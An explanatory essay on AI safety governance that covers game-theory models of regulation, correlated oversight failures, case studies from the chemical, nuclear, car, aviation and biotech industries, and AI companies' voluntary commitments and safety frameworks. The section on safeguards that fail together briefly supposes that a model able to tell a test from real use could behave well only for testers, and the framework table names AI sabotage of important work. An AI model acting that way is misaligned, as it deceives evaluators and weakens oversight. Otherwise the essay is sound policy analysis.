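Many AI products pass through at least two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the second company could make the product less safe, even though the risks depend on the use.

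Their simplest model has two players, a generalist that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The players then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level but not lower it. Buyers pay more for a safer product. Each player's costs rise with the square of what it contributes, so a company that does all the work spends more than two companies would in total if they shared it.

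In the paper's illustrative example, revenue equals the final level of safety. If the two players split revenue evenly and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety level is therefore 0.50.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the generalist now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does. The generalist can therefore contribute nothing, save all its costs and lose almost no revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and keeps almost none of the profit, but it is still slightly better off than if it left the market.

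| Minimum levels (even split of revenue) | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety can be larger than this. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist backfires, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A minimum of 0.38 would make it almost a quarter less safe. The result does not depend on the even split. When Laufer and colleagues let the players renegotiate after the announcement, the generalist contributes 0.245 and takes about 88% of the revenue, and the product's safety still ends up at 0.49. They prove that every game of this form has some weak rule that backfires, provided that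 both players get a share of the revenue.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. With strong enough minimums for both players, safety doubles and both make more money. They could not have achieved this through an informal agreement. If the generalist contributed 0.5 on trust, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, leaving the generalist with a profit of 0.125, less than if it had never tried. A rule that binds both prevents the specialist from doing this. This may also explain why some companies ask for regulation.

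Laufer and colleagues then added a second quality, performance, and solved almost 50,000 versions of the game by computer. Rules again backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist and were set just below the level of safety that the market would have produced. Rules that treated the two players roughly equally could again benefit both.

Both effects depend on the assumption that buyers pay for safety. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives wrong answers, but much less so for a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since its buyers would bear little of the harm. If revenue didn't depend on safety, neither player would spend on safety without a rule. A weak rule could not backfire, because there would be no voluntary effort to reduce, and a strict rule would raise safety only at the companies' expense. The backfiring result is a good reason to regulate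 model developers as well as the companies that adapt their models, but it has little bearing on catastrophic misuse.

### Promises in a race

Rival developers face a different problem, because each may lose the market if it is more careful than the others. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two companies. In each round, a company either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a company that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

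Whether precautions are better for society depends on the risk of disaster. In the main example, which uses made-up parameters, skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is above about 78%, companies choose to be careful on their own. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if both companies were careful, but they race instead. Below 33%, racing is better for society too in the model, because the benefits arrive sooner.

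If a regulator punishes every company that skips precautions, it discourages racing even when racing is beneficial in the model. A regulator could avoid this if it knew the exact level of risk, but nobody knows that for a new technology. Han and colleagues propose letting companies choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishing only signatories that break it. The other company or an outside institution could impose the penalty, which slows the offender down. In their simulations, most companies refused to sign and raced when the risk was low, and signed and complied when it was intermediate.

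The agreement works in the middle range because signatories are careful only when their rival also signs. A company that refuses can't take advantage of a careful rival, because the rival will race as well. This is less reassuring with five or six developers than with two, since one refusal might release all the others. When punishment was inefficient in the model, some companies signed and cheated. The result supports enforceable promises, but most early AI commitments had no penalty attached.

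In the model that produces the 33% threshold, a risk-taker that causes a disaster loses its own winnings, but nobody else is harmed. If each disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the same arithmetic would lower the threshold to about 3%. For a pandemic or another catastrophe, the threshold would be far lower still, and the range in which over-regulation is the main worry would almost disappear.

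### Who gives the regulator a reason to work?

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier models' assumption that regulators want to do their job, which matters especially for the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. In its model, users decide whether to trust AI, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Enforcement costs regulators money but doesn't change their income, so they stop enforcing. Developers then stop complying, and heavier penalties make no difference because nobody imposes them.

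One remedy is to reward regulators for catching offenders. The regulator's gain from enforcing then becomes

−c + x(1 − y)(b − v)

where c is the cost of enforcement, x is the share of users who trust AI, y is the share of developers that comply, b is the reward for catching an offender and v is the cost of punishing one. If every developer complies, y equals 1 and the gain is −c. The reward disappears just when the policy has succeeded, so regulators have a reason to stop looking.

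*Both eyes open* (2023), which studies markets for private regulators, reports a similar problem with bounty incentives, where regulators are paid only when they catch unsafe behaviour. These destabilise the market. Vigilant incentives, where the government pays regulators unless they fail to detect unsafe behaviour, work better because regulators still earn their fee when every company behaves well. Unless companies could do a lot of harm to outsiders, the payments should not be too generous, because that risks over-regulation.

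A vigilant incentive requires the government to find what the private regulator missed, which is hardest for rare catastrophes. *Both eyes open* therefore concludes that regulatory markets still need a vigilant government regulator, so they reduce the state's need for expertise but do not remove it.

Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who trust AI only if its regulator has a good record. A regulator that neglects its work then loses income even if every developer complies, so it still has an incentive to do that work, provided that enforcement is not too expensive. Users would need to see how well a regulator performs and care about it, and they may care less about harm to strangers than about a product that fails them.

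### Safeguards that fail together

If every instrument has weaknesses, using several seems sensible. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. A dangerous model might face three checks: the developer's own safety framework, a public testing institute and an external auditor. If each misses the danger 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

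If half of each check's failures come from one shared cause, that cause makes all three checks fail together 10% of the time. For example, the institute and the auditor might both rely on the developer's own tests, and those tests might be wrong. Adding the rare cases in which all three fail for separate reasons brings the total to just over 10%, about 13 times the figure for independent checks, even though each check on its own is as reliable as before.

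Adding a fourth check with the same dependence would barely change this figure, whereas a fourth independent check would cut the figure for independent checks to 0.16%. Reducing the dependence would help much more. If the institute and the auditor ran enough tests of their own to cut the probability of the shared cause from 10% to 2%, with each check still failing 20% of the time, all three would fail together in about 2.6% of cases. These illustrative figures suggest that a new oversight body adds little protection if it only reads what the developer sends it. Independent tests can also share a weakness, since a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well for all three testers.

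The calculation also treats each check's failure rate as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the generalist stopped contributing as soon as the specialist had to meet a minimum. Similarly, a developer might test less carefully if it expects an institute to catch its mistakes, or an institute without time to examine a problem might assume that the auditor has done so.

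### Which assumptions match AI companies?

Researchers have checked very few of these assumptions against the behaviour of AI companies. The formal models of AI by Han and colleagues, Laufer and colleagues, and Alalawi and colleagues use proofs and simulations rather than company data.

The limit on liability is the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on company accounts. The largest developers could pay for damage at the $1 billion threshold in several US state bills, but none could pay for a serious pandemic. Liability may therefore give these companies a reasonable incentive to prevent the smaller disasters the bills cover, but not the largest ones.

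Research on pollution gives some support to the idea that companies promise more when they expect a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that a greater threat of regulation, which they measured by membership of conservation groups, led American companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. For AI, the only evidence is a rough match in timing between the companies' 2023 promises and governments' consideration of regulation. Nobody can observe what companies would have promised without the prospect of regulation, and the promises also had commercial benefits, such as reassuring customers. It is just as hard to tell whether the promises led legislators to ask for less, since those who passed the more modest state bills may simply have copied the best practices they could find.

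There is even less evidence on the backfiring effect. A direct test would measure whether model developers reduce their safety work when a new rule falls on their customers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems might allow this test from December 2027, but the AI Act already places duties on model developers too, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

The race model assumes that precautions slow developers down and that signatories can penalise a rival who cheats. Long tests before a release plausibly do slow developers down, but nobody has measured the delay well enough to set the model's speed parameter. The main AI commitments don't fit the second assumption, because they gave signatories no agreed way to penalise each other.

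The 50% in the example is a guess at the share of failures that different checks have in common, which may be the most practical of these quantities to measure. A testing institute could plant known flaws in several models, give the models to both the developer's testers and an outside auditor, and count the flaws that both miss.

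## What happened in other industries

Several older industries have tried combinations of promises, outside checks and law, and some kept records good enough to show what happened. The chemical industry offers the strongest evidence because researchers could compare companies that made the promise with those that did not.

### Chemicals: a promise without a penalty

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the results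 to the association once a year.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. It used the toxic-release reports that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

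Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement. In one company-level estimate, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also protect companies with poor records, since they could point to their principles after an accident.

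Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison less certain. When King and Lenox looked at how each company changed over time, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this test depends on the few companies that joined or left partway through. They accounted for companies' choice to join by looking at pressures on each company's other plants. For example, strict local politics in New Jersey might push a company to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant even though nothing in Louisiana has changed. They still found no reduction in pollution on average, and in some versions of the analysis members' plants polluted more than comparable ones.

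The chemical industry's self-regulation programme seems to have worked better on accidents than on routine emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar outsiders, put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is quite uncertain. A plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion is costly for the company and embarrassing for its competitors, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to others after the programme began, so it seems to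 have protected the industry's reputation.

By 2000, the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance, and critics doubted that it would. In 2005 it began requiring all members to be certified by outside auditors by the end of 2007 and recertified every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

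This may be because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but certification did not require a particular level of emissions. The programme may also have had less to add, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The programme continues, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, this does not show whether the programme caused the cut.

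Under AI safety frameworks, as under early Responsible Care, each company sets its own targets and mostly judges its own progress. A study like King and Lenox's would be much harder to do for AI developers, because no public register records how dangerous each model is or how well its safeguards work. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

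The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the other owners of American reactors. The public could decide to do without nuclear power, since the owners had other ways to generate electricity. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told his peers. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this idea and describes how the industry came to regulate itself with surprising success.

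In December 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and promised to let it inspect their plants against standards of excellence that went beyond the federal minimum. By 2010 it had about 400 employees and paid them industry salaries. Around 20 people, including engineers on loan from other utilities, inspected each site every two years. They read procedures and watched crews at work and in simulators, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

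Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed a meeting of chief executives how each of their plants had scored. One executive called this "management by embarrassment" and told the researcher Joseph Rees that nobody wanted to look like a poor performer among his peers (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, but Rees found their wording oddly tactful, because the executives worried about the risks of blunt criticism in print. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said that discussions became more candid. Publishing safety assessments can therefore make them less candid, though keeping them secret leaves the public unable to judge the inspectors.

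Besides embarrassment, utilities faced pressure from their insurer and their regulator. Their mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top INPO grades and expected its customers to belong to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. Some employees at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant slept on the job, and from late 1984 INPO repeatedly reported serious problems there that managers failed to fix. The NRC shut the plant in 1987. When the company submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the NRC acted, but INPO's expertise then made it difficult for the company to get away with a weak plan. In practice this came close to enforced self-regulation, although INPO's standards were separate from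 the law.

American nuclear reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned outages became rarer, especially at the plants that had performed worst before 1979, and the country has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also list changes at the NRC, mergers that left fewer and more experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded reliable output. Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing INPO members with non-members, because every utility joined.

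Not everyone agrees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a strong regulator backing up INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, argued that the NRC had given in to the industry, and quoted an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 1996, when INPO had existed for 16 years, all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were on the NRC's list of plants that needed more attention, after years of complaints from employees.

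Frontier AI also has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But a reactor cannot operate without a federal licence, while AI developers usually need none. Most utilities in INPO's early years also had regulated prices and little reason to hide safety lessons from each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Taylor and Wolak worried that competition could weaken safety even in nuclear power. A reactor that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sell its power for as much as $3,000 during a shortage, which gives its owner a strong reason to postpone a repair. An AI developer about to overtake its rivals has a similar reason to postpone safety work.

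### Cars: a clear target that the industry missed

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The average had been 186 grams in 1995, so this meant a 25% cut. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. Together the three groups sold about 90% of the EU's cars, according to DieselNet's page on the agreements. Carmakers already had to put their models through a standard emissions test, and the Commission reported on progress every year.

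The carmakers wanted to avoid legislation, as IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explains, so the deal closely matches the threat-of-law model. By 2003, eight years into the thirteen-year period between the baseline and the deadline, they had cut average emissions by almost 12%, not quite half of what they had promised. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) says it was clear by 2006 that ACEA would miss its target. In 2008 the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut.

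The promise was collective, which probably contributed to the shortfall. Each association had to reach an average, but no carmaker had its own target, so a company that sold heavy cars could leave the effort to others. There was also no fine for failure, and the only penalty was the law the industry had hoped to avoid, which took more than a decade to arrive.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) corrected both weaknesses. It set an average of 130 grams for new cars, gave each manufacturer a target based on the weight of its cars, and imposed a fine for every gram above that target. The European Commission (2009) explained that it had stopped monitoring the old promise because the regulation had superseded it. New cars met the 130-gram average in 2013, two years before the requirement applied to every manufacturer's whole fleet.

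Transport & Environment credits high oil prices and new car taxes, as well as the law, for the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, later found that the gap between official laboratory results and ordinary driving had grown from about 10% in the early 2000s to about 40% by the mid-2010s. Manufacturers had become better at passing the test, so some of the official improvement did not occur in ordinary driving.

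Like the early AI commitments, the carmakers' promise came while governments were considering laws. But it was more precise than most AI commitments, with a numerical target and a deadline, so everyone could see when the carmakers broke it.

### Aviation: when the company does the regulator's work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it has too few specialists to examine each part. It therefore authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. These employees promise to represent the FAA's interests while they judge their employer's designs. From 2009, Boeing ran this system itself and selected the employees who took part. There were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work.

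In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During design, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials didn't know this. The agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

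The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, but that Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of how MCAS worked.

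The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, it estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

Delegation had a respectable record before this. US passenger airlines had no fatal accidents from February 2009 to April 2018. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere.

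An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results would be in a similar position to the FAA, with fewer advantages. The FAA had decades of accident data, detailed design standards and the power to ground a fleet, but it still failed to understand one system on a familiar aircraft. Its strong sanctions made little difference when nobody had told it what was wrong.

### Recombinant DNA: safety as a condition of a grant

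In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

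The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to check the work, and it could lose its NIH funding over a breach. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without the required approval.

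The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no public money. Many companies said they would follow them anyway, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city. Congress considered several bills that year and passed none. The scientists' restraint may have helped persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary, as critics of voluntary commitments would expect. The lack of a law seems to have done little harm, because later experiments suggested the risk was much smaller than people had feared. NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, without needing a vote in Congress.

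No serious outbreak is known to have come from this research, but it is hard to give the guidelines much credit for that if there was little danger to begin with. They are better evidence that a funder can make scientists follow a safety procedure and can change it quickly when the evidence changes.

The reach of safety conditions attached to public grants depends on who funds the work. In the 1970s most of the relevant laboratories needed public grants, whereas private investors and customers finance frontier AI. Similar conditions on AI grants would apply to universities but not to the companies with the most capable models. Governments might have more influence over those companies by attaching safety conditions to large contracts.

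### What the successes share

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, later listed what effective self-regulation programmes have in common in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO and the NIH guidelines both fit this description fairly well.

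| Case | What people outside the company or laboratory checked | What it could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Very little | Membership, in theory | No better on pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management systems | Its certificate and membership | No measurable further gain |
| INPO | How the plant ran | Cheaper insurance, and its licence to operate | Large improvement, with several possible causes |
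| Carmakers' promise | Average emissions | Nothing individually; the industry risked a law | About 70% of the promised cut |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Part of the design, with incomplete information | Approval to sell or fly the aircraft | Two crashes |
| NIH guidelines | Plans for experiments, mostly through local committees | Research grants | Wide compliance; the danger was probably small |

The carmakers' promise failed despite good measurement because no company faced consequences for a bad result. Outside audits of management systems added no measurable benefit to Responsible Care. The FAA had the most severe penalty of all but lacked the information to use it. These cases suggest that somebody has to see how a company actually performs, and somebody has to be able to act on that information. They can be different organisations, as INPO and the NRC were.

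King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only partly supports this, because INPO was an outsider to each plant but not to the industry. Chief executives of utilities sat on its board, their companies paid for it, and many of its inspectors were on loan from the industry. Engineers from rival AI developers might also make useful inspectors, if the companies could agree on how to protect their secrets.

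Responsible Care's effect on accidents is a partial exception to the pattern, because it appeared before certification was introduced and without any expulsions. If the effect is real, companies can sometimes keep a promise without much pressure when keeping it also serves their interests. An AI developer has a similar interest in preventing a failure that would embarrass it immediately, but a weaker interest in preventing harm that nobody could trace back to it.

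### How far the comparison goes

These cases are well known partly because they succeeded or failed strikingly, and less prominent programmes might show a different pattern. The five cases also differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered. Only the chemicals case has a proper comparison group. Bhopal and Three Mile Island would have pushed companies to improve even without a new programme, so reforms that follow a disaster tend to look more effective than they were.

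The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. According to POGO's report, the NRC itself had put the chance of another severe accident at about 50% over twenty years. If that had been right and nothing had improved, the industry would still have had a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of going forty years without one. A few years without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence that AI companies' safeguards work.

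AI also changes much faster than any of these technologies. INPO could visit a plant every two years because the reactor changed little between visits, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. The older industries also had accepted measures, such as grams of CO2 or pounds of a toxic chemical, while there is no comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. Even the accepted measures had flaws, as the carmakers' laboratory tests showed.

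Competition between countries makes the INPO approach especially hard to copy. American utilities could not lose their local customers to a reactor in China, so slow, careful inspections did them little commercial harm. The carmakers' case is more encouraging, because Japanese and Korean companies accepted the same target to keep selling in Europe, and the later regulation also applied to them. A large market can impose similar conditions on foreign AI developers, but it has much less influence over models they use only in their own laboratories.

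## What AI companies promised and what they did

The first promises by AI companies, unlike the European carmakers' promise, had no numerical target or deadline, so researchers checking them had to decide what counted as keeping them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) groups the commitments by purpose. For safety, the companies promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. For security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a trained model work)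 from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, on public trust, were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released a new model untested without breaking the commitment. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

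The companies intended the commitments to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues, but didn't say who would decide when that had happened. The new laws on frontier AI overlap much more with the promise to test for dangerous abilities than with, for example, the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws. A signatory could now plausibly argue either that its commitments have lapsed or that they still apply.

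Sixteen companies went further in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and publish this in a safety framework before a summit in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so it also decided how strict that last promise was.

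More companies signed later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Publishing a document was about the easiest promise to keep, but a third of these eighteen companies broke it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

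### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers every step from defining a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, to deciding what to do about it.

The process starts with a capability threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

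Anthropic then has to test whether a model can do this, which has proved difficult. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But passing a quick test doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a much longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

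If a model reaches the threshold, or might have reached it, the company applies stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its current set AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and has used it for the relevant models since May 2025. It includes classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and has security controls against the theft of model weights.

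Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board's members. The report needs both bodies' approval only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

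The last part of the framework is its exceptions, and Anthropic's exceptions concern its competitors. The company distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not promise to meet the second standard if other developers do not.

| Threshold in Version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
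|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend the same safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
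| AI has the access and skill to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| AI automates or greatly speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and get an outside review | Make a strong argument that users backed by states, company insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

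In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet both standards, but in the last it makes no guarantee about how safe its models will be. Throughout the table, words such as "significantly" and "strong argument" leave a lot to judgement, and under this policy the company's own executives do most of the judging.

### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the research organisation SaferAI at the time, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the company never mentioned the subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas.

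| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best passages from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are sufficient or whether the company has quietly lowered its standards. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Seven of the twelve scored nothing on internal audit.

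The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems. The gap is widest in governance, where they could borrow practices such as internal audit from other industries.

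A high score doesn't necessarily mean a framework is safe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company described a process, so a company could score well on thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third, although the scores and the reasons for them are public. The ranking also depends on what the assessors look at. In this study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

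xAI shows how far a document and a company's conduct can diverge. It promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. The order of events doesn't prove a motive, but a threshold isn't much of a constraint if a company can delete it after a model has crossed it.

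### Scoring public conduct

Wang and colleagues examined what companies had done about the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

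The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' ordinary business practices were probably closer to the commitments from the start. If so, the commitments explain less of those companies' higher scores than it appears.

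Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The rubric itself accounts for at most about 3 of the 34 percentage points between them, because companies earned one of its 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other results. The average cannot exceed 20.8% when eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two-thirds. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US testing institute.

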